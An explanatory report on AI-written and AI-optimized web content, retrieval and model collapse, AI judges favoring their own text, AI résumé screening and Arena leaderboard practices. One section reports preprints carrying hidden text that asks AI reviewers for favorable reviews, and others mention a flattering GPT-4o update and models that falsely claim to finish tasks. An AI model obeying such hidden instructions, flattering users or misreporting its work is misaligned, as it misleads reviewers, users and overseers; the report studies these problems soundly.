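Articles that publishers write for AI engines, such as BCN's sponsored rankings, become part of the web that those engines search and that developers use to train models. Whether this spoils the data depends on whether the web gains machine-written text, gains text tailored to AI engines, or loses original human material. These changes often occur together, but each can happen alone. A hospital may have a model draft a leaflet without thinking about search engines, an editor may rewrite a page for ChatGPT by hand, and a newspaper may close its investigations desk while its old articles stay online.

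Researchers know most about machine-written text because they have software that detects it, though imperfectly. They have no such software for text optimized for search engines, which can look exactly like text written for readers. The main simulations of AI search use pages that are both machine-written and aimed at a particular question, so their results combine the effects of both changes. Evidence about the loss of human material comes from studies of question-and-answer forums and of websites that block crawlers.

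### How much of the web is AI-written

Estimates of the AI-generated share of web content in 2026 range from 10% to 50%, largely because researchers counted different things. The main estimates all rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is also a major source of training data. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, uses a sample of English-language pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrects for the errors of AI-text detectors. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers only articles, grouped by publication date.

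| What the researchers counted | Share with AI text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| English-language pages online in July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| Pages in all languages online in August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English-only pages online in August 2026 | 33% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English-language pages published since ChatGPT's launch | Over a third | Bestvater and colleagues |
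| English-language articles published in early 2026 | 50% | Graphite |

Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English pages is three times the Pew Research Center's, although both teams used the detector Open Pangram. Pew counted pages with significant signs of AI writing, while Visokay and colleagues counted any page that a model had written or revised. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with very little text and adjusted for AI writing that the detectors missed. It is unclear how much each difference contributes to the gap. Pew's figure for pages published since ChatGPT's launch is less reliable than its 10% figure because only 10% to 15% of the sampled pages carry a publication date, according to Pew's description of its methods.

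AI's share of new articles has stayed near 50% for five quarters, according to Graphite, yet its share of all pages is still rising. This can happen when new pages replace older ones, fewer of which are AI-written. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 pages, of which 200 are AI-written. If 200 random pages disappear and 200 new ones take their place, half of them AI-written, the archive will contain about 260 AI-written pages. The share rises from 20% to 26% even though the mix of new pages hasn't changed. This doesn't explain why the rise has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024 to 8.1 since January 2025. The share is still far below the 90% that Europol forecast in 2022 for 2026, a figure cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

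Public institutions publish much less AI text than businesses do. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. It was least common on the sites that other important sites link to most (11.6%) and most common on the sites with the fewest such links (27.5%), so an engine that favors well-linked sites should meet less AI text than a random sample of the web contains. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025 that detected AI in roughly 9% of articles, mostly at small local outlets.

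All these figures depend on detectors, whose error rates vary widely with the test. Graphite had three recent models write 2,000 articles each, and the detector Pangram missed 1.4% of them. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested Pangram on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists and experts had identified as AI-written, and it missed 31%. Unedited output from a simple prompt is probably easier to recognize than what people publish, though people may have written some of the 105 articles. Commercial interests are also involved, since Graphite sells search and AI-visibility services, and three companies that sell AI detection let it use their tools.

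A 2026 study quoted in infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2026) found no statistically significant evidence that the spread of AI text had made the web less accurate or less varied in style. This does not show that AI text had no effect, but it is a reason not to treat the share of AI-written text as a measure of damage.

### AI-written pages among cited sources

Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four answer engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment and collected 26,266 cited sources. They could extract text from 73% of the sources, and the AI-text detector Pangram classified about 16% of those as AI-written. Copilot had the highest share at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. If Pangram misses 31% of AI-written pages and never flags a human-written one, the actual overall share would be about 23%.

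In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) found far more AI text in ChatGPT's citations, 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. They asked mostly for comparisons of products, businesses and places, where commercial pages are common. They also used a different detector, GPTZero, and counted its "mixed" results as AI-written, whereas Allaham and Diakopoulos excluded Pangram's least certain category. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean that a headline about "AI-written citations" could accurately give either 7% or 43% for ChatGPT.

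Druck and Smith work at Graphite, whose report on new articles says that AI-written articles largely do not appear in ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with the 42.7% figure. The report cites a separate study for this claim, and the two studies may have used different questions.

In June, 45.8% of the sources for comparison questions, such as "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?", were AI-written, against 27.5% for more general advice. Marketers care most about comparison questions, so the gap fits the idea that companies use AI to mass-produce pages for answer engines. The evidence is weak, because Druck and Smith did not investigate who had published the pages or why.

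### Copies crowd out the originals

*Retrieval collapse* occurs when pages written by machines or for search engines crowd the retrieved evidence, so that answers rest on few independent sources. Yu, Kim and Kim, who work for the South Korean search company NAVER, simulated it in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) using 1,000 questions whose answers they knew. They collected ten pages from Google for each question. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote 20 articles per question by combining some of the ten pages. They told it to act as a search-optimization specialist and work in distinctive keywords from those pages.

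The researchers added one article per round, so by the end 20 of the 30 available pages were synthetic. In each round, either BM25, a standard method that matches words, or a language model chose the ten best pages. GPT-5-nano then answered the question from those pages.

| Synthetic share of available pages | Synthetic share of top ten: BM25 / language model | Correct answers: BM25 / language model |
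|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% / 0% | 68% / 68% |
| 33% | 43% / 45% | 69% / 70% |
| 50% | 68% / 76% | 69% / 71% |
| 67% | 81% / 80% | 68% / 70% |

Choosing ten of the final 30 pages at random would have made the top ten 67% synthetic on average, so the ranking programs added only about 14 percentage points. Their bias toward synthetic pages is clearer at the halfway stage, when the language model's top ten was 76% synthetic and the pool was 50% synthetic.

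There was little reason to expect accuracy to fall, because the synthetic articles were correct more often than the Google pages they came from (67% against 52%). Yu and colleagues consider the stable accuracy deceptive because it hides a loss of diversity. They did not measure diversity directly, but all 20 articles came from the same ten pages and so added no independent evidence. If one original page gave the wrong opening year for a bridge and GPT-5-nano copied the mistake into six articles, an engine that treats agreement as a sign of truth would find seven sources for the wrong year.

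Yu and colleagues ran a second simulation with misleading pages, in which a model replaced facts with plausible falsehoods. With BM25, such pages took 24% of the top ten when they made up half the pool and 19% when they made up two-thirds. The language-model ranker kept nearly all of them out. Even when BM25 ranked them in the top ten, the answering model almost never cited them, and accuracy fell only from 68% to 66%. But the pages may also have ranked badly because the model that wrote them didn't see the Google results, so they probably matched the questions less closely. A copy of a good page with one number changed would be harder to keep out.

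The simulation can't show whether machine writing or optimization caused the crowding, because every article in the main test involved both. Separating them would take two more sets of pages, one that people wrote to rank well and one that a model wrote without optimizing for ranking.

A real search engine also chooses from billions of pages instead of 30, and uses signals such as links and a site's reputation. AI text is most common on poorly linked sites, so these signals should reduce the crowding that Yu and colleagues found. They would help less if well-known magazines published the optimized pages, as some now do for advertisers.

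### When a model retrieves its own answers

Druck and Smith simulated a narrower problem, in which a model searches the web and finds articles based on its own earlier answers. They started from real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for 1,019 questions. A model answered each question ten times from these pages. It then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, which were added to the material for the next round.

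They did this in three ways. In the harshest version, they replaced all the source pages at once with the model's own articles. In a gentler version, they replaced one page per round. In the most realistic version, they added the new articles to a pool with the original pages, and a search tool selected what the model would read.

Of the 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. For comparison questions, collapse meant that all ten answers named the same items, regardless of wording or order. For other questions, it meant that another model classified every pair of answers it checked as paraphrases. By these definitions, 126 simulations (8%) had collapsed before the model received any of its own articles. Without such articles, the answers varied only as much as chance would predict.

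| Design, with GPT-5.2 Chat | Comparison questions that collapsed | Other questions that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every page | 88% | 91% |
| Replace one page per round | 88% | 95% |
| Add articles to a searchable pool | 77% | 75% |

After the gentler version had replaced one page, 23% of comparison questions had collapsed, close to the 29% that collapsed when the model had replaced every page. Models from Google and Anthropic showed the same pattern.

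The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for AI-written originals and 7.4% for human-written originals. Its own articles were more direct and better organized, but Druck and Smith still found an advantage of about 26 percentage points after allowing for quality. They couldn't tell whether the model favored its own style or pages that agreed with it. AI writing in general did not cause the collapse, since about 40% of the original pages for the comparison questions were already AI-written, yet only 3% of those questions had collapsed at the start.

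Which names survived was partly a matter of luck. In answers about the best streamers on the video site Twitch, xQc went from appearing in half of them to appearing in all of them, while Ninja, whom the model had mentioned often, disappeared. When the simulation was repeated, different names survived. In the same way, two equally good museums could end up with visibility scores of 100% and 0% without either having done anything to cause the difference.

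An institution could easily create such pages. A marketer who wants a hotel to appear in ChatGPT's answers might ask ChatGPT for the best hotels in town, add the client to the list and publish it. A travel writer might also use ChatGPT's list, for convenience, but write every sentence personally. AI detectors would not catch the second article, though its recommendations would still come from ChatGPT.

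Several features of the simulations make collapse more likely than in practice. Each new article answered the exact question and kept the model's answer unchanged. The simulations added no new information from outside, whereas in reality restaurants open and reporters visit them. Druck and Smith also hid the web addresses, so the model could not use them to give more weight to reliable sources. Each simulation used only one model, while real pages come from many models and people.

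They acknowledge that they have not shown that this kind of collapse is already happening. Some evidence suggests it hadn't gone far by early 2026, when Schulte and colleagues found that about half of an engine's sources changed from one day to the next, though different sources can still lead to the same answer.

### Why retraining loses variety

Retrieval can go wrong without any change to the model. *Model collapse*, by contrast, is a loss of variety and accuracy in models trained over generations on data that earlier models made. A simple simulation with a normal distribution, or bell curve, can show why it happens. The simulation draws 100 numbers from one bell curve, fits a new curve to them, draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeats.

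The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one. The standard fit, which divides by n, therefore comes out slightly too narrow, and the error compounds. With n numbers per generation,

expected variance after k generations = (1 − 1/n)ᵏ × original variance.

With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original.

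Dividing by n − 1 instead removes this bias but doesn't prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the spread still shrinks toward zero over a number of generations roughly equal to the number of samples. The expected variance stays constant only because a few runs with very large variance offset the many that have narrowed.

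Rare items disappear first. The formula of Suresh and colleagues gives a word that occurs once in the original text about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, and a word that occurs ten times about an 82% chance. A fact that only one local paper reported is roughly as likely to be lost as the word that occurs once. The formula also implies that common words in a corpus of billions would take a very long time to disappear.

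Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse famous with a 2024 paper in Nature. In an earlier version of the paper, they trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly trained it on its own output. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the model's error on real text rose at first, then leveled off at 12.5% to 50% above the starting point. Shumailov and colleagues still called this collapse because later models produced text that the original model would never have produced.

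Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They also showed that researchers had drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph, in which a model's error doubled and then leveled off. One team called this collapse, while another concluded that the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

### Keeping the old data

The experiments with the most alarming results discard all earlier data in each generation, which developers have no reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the earlier data is kept. They trained small language models on short children's stories and had each model write a new set of stories to train its successor. Error rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to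 the old ones.

Their mathematical explanation uses a much simpler linear model. If each generation trains only on the latest synthetic data, it adds as much error as the one before. If all the data are kept, generation i adds at most 1/i² as much error as the first, because each new batch is a smaller part of the whole. The total added error therefore never exceeds 1.65 times what the first generation adds. A synthetic dataset that grows each time but leaves out the original data falls in between, with generation i adding 1/i as much error as the first.

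| Generations | Latest data only | Larger synthetic dataset each time | All data kept (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories in the language experiment, so it shows that keeping earlier data stabilizes training, but not that human writing has a special protective effect. Keeping old data worked less well for pictures of faces. Error still rose, though more slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. An archive of old articles also lacks information about recent events, such as yesterday's council meeting.

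Some theoretical work is more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This differs from collapse through runaway error, in which the model gets worse.

Larger experiments haven't found such a sharp limit. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. Models trained on one-third AI-rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones could reach the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Textbook-style material that a model wrote from scratch was much less useful, and models trained on mixtures with a lot of it showed some signs of collapse. The study covered only one generation of synthetic data, so its results don't rule out slower damage over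 many generations.

A model can even learn entirely from synthetic text if that text is based on good human sources. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a collection of about 80 billion tokens (word fragments) that models generated mostly from some 58,000 Wikipedia articles. A small model trained on it beat otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia itself or on educational documents by 11 to 17 percentage points, but did poorly compared with other small models on some tests of broad web knowledge. The method generates more text from what Wikipedia's volunteers have already found out, so their work is still needed and becomes more valuable.

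Developers also filter the web pages they collect for training, and *RePro* (2025) notes that standard filtering often discards a large part of them. Filtering can remove nonsense and duplicates, but it can't add reports that were never written.

Language models have improved greatly since 2022, even as AI text has spread to about a quarter of web pages. This is strong evidence against the prediction that AI text would soon make new models useless. It doesn't show that the text is harmless, because developers have also used more computing power, better training methods and more carefully chosen data, and nobody can compare today's models with equally advanced ones trained on a web without AI text. Average scores can also rise while a model forgets rare facts, since few test questions depend on them. Schaeffer and colleagues reject the catastrophic predictions but still regard the loss of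 rare material as a real threat.

### Fewer human sources

The clearest evidence that people contribute less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less helpful at the time. ChatGPT was replacing more than basic or repeated questions, since user ratings of posts did not change significantly and experienced contributors cut back about as much as beginners.

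These people left Stack Overflow because they could get answers elsewhere, not because the site optimized its pages. Their conversations with ChatGPT are private, so other developers and the public can't learn from them, though OpenAI may be able to learn from some. A news publisher could lose reporters in a similar but less direct way, if AI answers reduce its visits and its advertising income falls. The traffic studies support the claim that AI answers reduce visits, but they didn't measure how much publishers cut their reporting as a result.

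Other human material still exists but is closed to AI companies. Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited the crawling rules of about 14,000 websites in 2024. Within a year, site owners had fully restricted at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training collection, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. These figures describe what owners permit, but crawlers can ignore the restrictions. The restrictions also don't remove pages from copies that developers already hold.

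Withdrawal matters more if the best sources are the most likely to withdraw. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite a study which found that reputable news sites were more likely to block AI crawlers than sites that spread misinformation. Suppose 80 reliable and 20 unreliable sites cover a subject, and 60% of the reliable sites and 10% of the unreliable ones block an engine's crawler. That leaves the engine with 32 reliable sites and 18 unreliable ones, so the unreliable share rises from 20% to 36% without anyone writing a new page. A careful ranking system could still avoid the unreliable sites by choosing only from the 32 reliable ones.

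### From an optimized page to a trained model

No study appears to have traced the effect of an institution's optimization through to a trained model. Researchers would have to show that the institution rewrote its pages for an engine, a crawler collected them, the developer's filters kept them, and the resulting model behaved differently because of them. Even the effect on retrieval is uncertain. None of the 45 studies Martinez reviewed found a technique with a stable, lasting effect on whether a page is retrieved across several engines.

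*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) comes closest to documenting the middle of this sequence, though the text it traces was designed to waste crawlers' time. Some website owners use a program called Nepenthes to trap AI crawlers in a maze of meaningless pages. Common Crawl had captured 53 pages from one such maze in 2025, and one of them was included in FineWeb, a public training collection. The page contained phrases such as "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", yet FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. When the researchers reproduced the filtering, about 3% of the maze pages passed. The study does not show that any model learned anything from the page.

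An optimized page should pass such filters more easily than gibberish, and some filters may favor it. *Gaperon* (2025) suggests that one quality filter may give higher scores to short questions with direct answers, because its developers trained it on text of that kind. Suppliers recommend the same format to publishers who want AI systems to cite them. If 10% of web pages used this format and a filter kept 20% of them but only 10% of other pages, the format would make up about 18% of the training data.

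The question-and-answer format alone probably does little harm. Kang and colleagues mixed ordinary pages with web text rewritten in this format, one of the styles they tested, and their models did not get worse at predicting general text. But that test would not show whether a model had learned to recommend the companies that wrote most of the answers, or had missed a warning that a publisher dropped because nobody asked about it.

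Researchers could test this with Common Crawl, which keeps dated copies of many pages. They could train one small model on pages from before a rewrite and another on the rewritten versions, keeping everything else the same. Institutions would need to disclose which pages they had rewritten for AI and when. The website Glasp has such a record, but its summaries of YouTube videos would be a poor substitute for hospital advice or local news.

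## Experiments and audits of evaluation: writing for AI judges

Institutions can change AI systems through scores as well as through the text they publish. Developers use scores to choose between versions of a model and to train the next one, and employers use language models to score job applicants. Applicants, authors and developers can learn what earns a high score and produce more of it, much as law schools did with their ranking.

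### How the scores are made

A benchmark is usually a fixed set of questions with known answers. It is easy to repeat, but a developer can train a model on similar questions or, by accident, on the questions themselves. User ratings, such as a thumbs-up in ChatGPT, come from real use, but people may rate an answer highly because it agrees with them.

Public votes come mainly from Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes. Arena turns the votes into ratings, and developers can adapt their models to what its visitors like.

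An LLM judge replaces these people. It is fast and cheap, but its quirks affect every score it gives, and it may be closely related to the system under test. Martinez points out that in the 2023 study that named GEO, one measure of visibility came from a judge in the same model family as the engine that wrote the answers.

### Do AI judges favor their own writing?

*Self-preference* is the tendency of an LLM judge to rate its own output above equally good text from elsewhere. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested it on summaries of 2,000 news articles. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each compared their own summaries with those of the other models and of people, without being told who had written which. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers averaged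 over both orders.

The study had no human ratings of quality to compare with the models' choices, but the models' scores can be compared with each other. If two models judged only quality, their scores for preferring their own summaries over the other's would add up to 1. Scores of 0.7 and 0.6, for example, can't both be right. The actual scores added up to more than 1, so at least one model in each pair favored its own summaries.

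Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models favored their own summaries because they recognized them as their own. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own writing better, self-preference rose along with recognition. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. The researchers acknowledged that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) adds that drawing judges and competitors from the same small pool gave each judge a different set of competitors, which makes the cause of self-preference harder to identify.

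A correction in 2026 removed most of the apparent effect. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. To allow for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. True self-preference is then

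probability of choosing its own inferior answer − probability of choosing another model's inferior answer.

On one instruction-following test, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own inferior answers 37.6% of the time. But it also chose other models' inferior answers 32.7% of the time, which leaves a self-preference of only 4.9 percentage points. Across the four earlier studies that Roytburg and colleagues reran, the judges' uncertainty about which answer was better accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

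In their rerun of the news summaries, the effect reversed. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries about 49% of the time on one set of articles and other models' inferior summaries about 67% of the time. This comparison rests on only 59 summaries, and another model, GPT-5, decided which were inferior. Some self-preference survived the correction on a multiple-choice test, where Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 23 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers.

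### AI writing against human writing

The correction compares models only with one another, so it leaves open whether AI judges undervalue text that people wrote. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (*AI–AI bias*, 2025) gave models pairs of descriptions of the same thing, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which product to buy, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to watch. To allow for real differences in quality, they also asked people who didn't know which description a model had written to choose from the same pairs.

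| Text that GPT-4 wrote | Chosen by people | Chosen by models | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 product descriptions | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| 100 paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| 250 film summaries | 58% | 70% | 12 |

People also preferred the AI versions of the papers and films, so part of the models' preference may reflect better writing. Better writing is a harder explanation to support for products, since people mostly preferred the human version. With descriptions by the older GPT-3.5, the gap was 37 points for products, 11 for papers and slightly below zero for films.

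The human comparison is weak. Only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of text, and they may not shop like ordinary customers. The film test is also less controlled, because the model wrote its summary from the title and year alone, so the two versions could differ in content. But the models' tendency to choose whichever text came first could hide some of the bias. A model that picks the first text 80% of the time, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases, will choose AI text only 58% of the time overall.

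### When a model screens job applicants

A similar preference could keep people from getting interviews. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. A model read each résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary within a set range of lengths. The same model then compared its summary with the human one, in random order, and chose the stronger.

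Xu and colleagues adjusted for length, tone, complexity and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The larger models still showed a bias of 67% to 82%, defined as

bias = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

where p is the probability that a model chooses its own summary. GPT-4o's bias of 82% therefore means that it chose its own summary about 91% of the time. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, describe the 67% to 82% as the share of choices, which understates the result.

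The bias was weaker and less consistent when both summaries came from models. After the same adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12%, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. Applicants therefore probably gain more from using any good model than from guessing which one the employer uses. Xu and colleagues also asked people to judge some of the pairs, and found that models chose their own summaries even where people preferred the human version. However, only three people judged each comparison, and the check couldn't show whether models favor themselves over other models.

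In simulated shortlists, candidates with an AI-written summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be selected, depending on the occupation. If these figures are ratios, those candidates took about 55% to 62% of the places instead of half. But the models had only brief summaries, while real screening software also has the candidate's work history.

Pagan and colleagues tested how AI judges' scores change when the judges are given more information about a candidate. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine models scored them from 1 to 10. When the judges were given only the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the highest-rated writer, had a 0.45-point advantage over the average writer. The advantage fell to 0.12 points when the judges were also given the candidate's CV.

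Adding letters by the same model to every application pushed about two of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. The researchers then gave the stronger half of the candidates letters from one model and the weaker half letters from another. In the worst pairing, this mismatch displaced an additional 1.8 of the stronger candidates. An applicant who missed an interview because of the mismatch could not know that it was the reason.

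These results don't contradict those of Xu and colleagues, because every letter came from a model. The small free models that run on a laptop ranked last, and Pagan and colleagues argue that this harms poorer applicants, who they say can run only those models. That seems doubtful, because several commercial chatbots have free versions. The applicants in the study hadn't chosen the jobs, so real letters might differ more in substance.

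Neither study shows applicants choosing a model to match an employer's. There is better evidence that applications have become less informative. Pagan and colleagues cite Galdin and Silbert's analysis of the website Freelancer.com, which found that widespread AI use turned written applications into "cheap talk" and that employers hired high-ability workers 19% less often.

AI screening can also reward applicants for their opinions. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that models marked down candidates who expressed skepticism about AI, though real differences in qualifications mattered more. Applicants who noticed this could remove their doubts from their applications, and a company that wanted someone to question its AI purchases would then have trouble finding one.

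The law deals mainly with bias against protected groups, which don't include applicants who used an unfavored writing tool or none. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose screening software nearly all Fortune 500 companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

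### Papers addressed to AI reviewers

Some researchers have tried to influence AI judges directly. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 preprints, from 14 institutions in eight countries, that contained hidden text asking AI reviewers for a favorable review. The text was white or very small so that people wouldn't notice it. A co-author of one paper called this inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper. Another researcher defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who break the rules by using AI. But a hidden request for something harmless, such as an unusual phrase, could also catch them.

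The International Conference on Machine Learning also distinguished hidden requests for a favorable review from hidden text meant only to detect AI use. It accepted the detection text but declared the requests misconduct and compared them to offering a bribe, even though it had forbidden its reviewers to use language models to write reviews. At the time, Elsevier banned AI reviewing, while Springer Nature allowed it for parts of the process. The discovery of the hidden requests showed that authors had tried to influence reviews, but not whether any paper received a better one.

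Hidden instructions are easy to condemn once someone finds them. But an author who has a model polish an abstract breaks no rule at many journals, and might benefit from the preference that Laurito and colleagues measured.

AI assessment could also influence what researchers study. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, found that the model GPT-OSS-120B gave higher scores to articles about viruses, genes and cells than to those about surveys, patients and students. The favored articles may have been better, but another model, Gemma 3 27B, gave relatively higher scores to machine learning research, so the two models can't both be unbiased. A university that used one of them to distribute research money could shift its priorities without deciding to.

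### AI developers and the Arena ranking

AI developers are dependent institutions too, since investors, customers and journalists compare their models on rankings that others run. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 did well on Arena, one such ranking, with a version Meta had not released to the public. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes a statement in which Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

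Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the release. The researchers examined records of two million Arena votes and found that a few large developers could try many versions and publish only the score of the one they released. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor in the ranking.

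Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good, because the top score, like that of a publisher's most-cited page, owes something to luck. If the random errors in the ratings are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard error σ, then

expected highest rating = true rating + σ × m,

where m depends on the number of versions. It is about 1.5 for 10 versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The table applies this to two margins of error. The first is roughly what 3,000 votes would give, judging by margins Arena published in 2026. The second is the margin on one of the scores in the dispute.

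| Equally good versions tested | Inflation if the margin is ±15 | Inflation if the margin is ±27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 12 | 21 |
| 27 | 15 | 28 |
| 50 | 17 | 31 |

In its reply, Arena estimated the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is of the same order. It rejected a simulation in the paper that showed gains of more than 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the size of the error arbitrarily. Arena was probably right to reject it, since by the formula, 50 versions would produce a 100-point gain only if the margin were about ±87. But even 11 points can matter, as only about 15 points separated the first and tenth models in the overall ranking in early September 2026.

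Arena also argued that the inflation disappears as new votes arrive. If a model was chosen on 3,000 votes and then receives 27,000 new ones, about nine-tenths of the inflation will be gone. By then, however, the launch-week news coverage has already appeared. New votes also can't correct for a model tuned to voters' tastes, because the new voters probably share those tastes.

Arena denied favoring large companies. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several versions if Arena had the capacity, and that large companies simply build more models. It published only the score of the released model, so that developers could not report just their highest test result. Willison objected that a company can still use the scores to choose which model to release and leave the other scores unpublished.

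IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on the rankings, shows that Arena now publishes margins of error and vote counts and marks some new models as "preliminary". In 2025, Arena promised a similar label, "provisional", for models whose developers had tested more than ten versions at once, though the current label may follow a different rule.

Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Its customers include the developers it ranks, so they and Arena now depend on each other. This is a conflict of interest, but not evidence that anyone has bought a higher ranking. Arena has added a ranking of how often models take actions nobody asked for,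 attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task.

### How scores return to training

Developers use scores in training in two main ways. In preference training, they collect pairs of answers, label the better answer in each pair, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these labels. They then adjust the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also use scores to filter training texts. In both cases, the new model can learn the scorer's mistakes along with its good judgments.

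At the rates Laurito and colleagues found for product descriptions, a developer who had models label 1,000 pairs would get about 890 labels favoring the AI-written text, compared with about 360 if people labeled them. A model trained on the models' labels would learn to write in a style that most of those people liked less.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this signal had probably contributed to the problem.

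The evidence on Arena votes is partly experimental. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in their training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this test has 500 fixed questions and an LLM judge, so it can't show how much a model would gain with human voters. That limit is fair, but the experiment does show that a developer with Arena data can prepare for similar tests. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, partly because Arena shows the best models more often. They didn't establish how much of it either company used for training.

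The rest is inference, because no study appears to have shown that an AI judge's bias toward AI writing changed a released model, or that applications and papers written for AI judges were included in preference data. Developers also combine many signals and can correct for known biases, so a judge's flaws will not necessarily affect the model.

### Reducing the bias

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore who wrote the text. In tests by Xu and colleagues, this cut GPT-4o's bias against human-written summaries from 82% to 61%, and Llama 3.3's from 79% to 30%. Having two small models vote alongside GPT-4o worked better, reducing the bias of the majority vote to 30%.

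That result is less impressive than it looks, because two coin tosses would do almost as well. If GPT-4o chooses its own summary 91% of the time and the other two votes are random, the majority chooses that summary

0.91 × 0.75 + 0.09 × 0.25 ≈ 0.705

of the time, which is a bias of 41%. Adding judges that can't tell good summaries from bad ones reduces bias, but it also reduces accuracy. An employer should therefore check whether a mixed panel still recognizes the better candidate.

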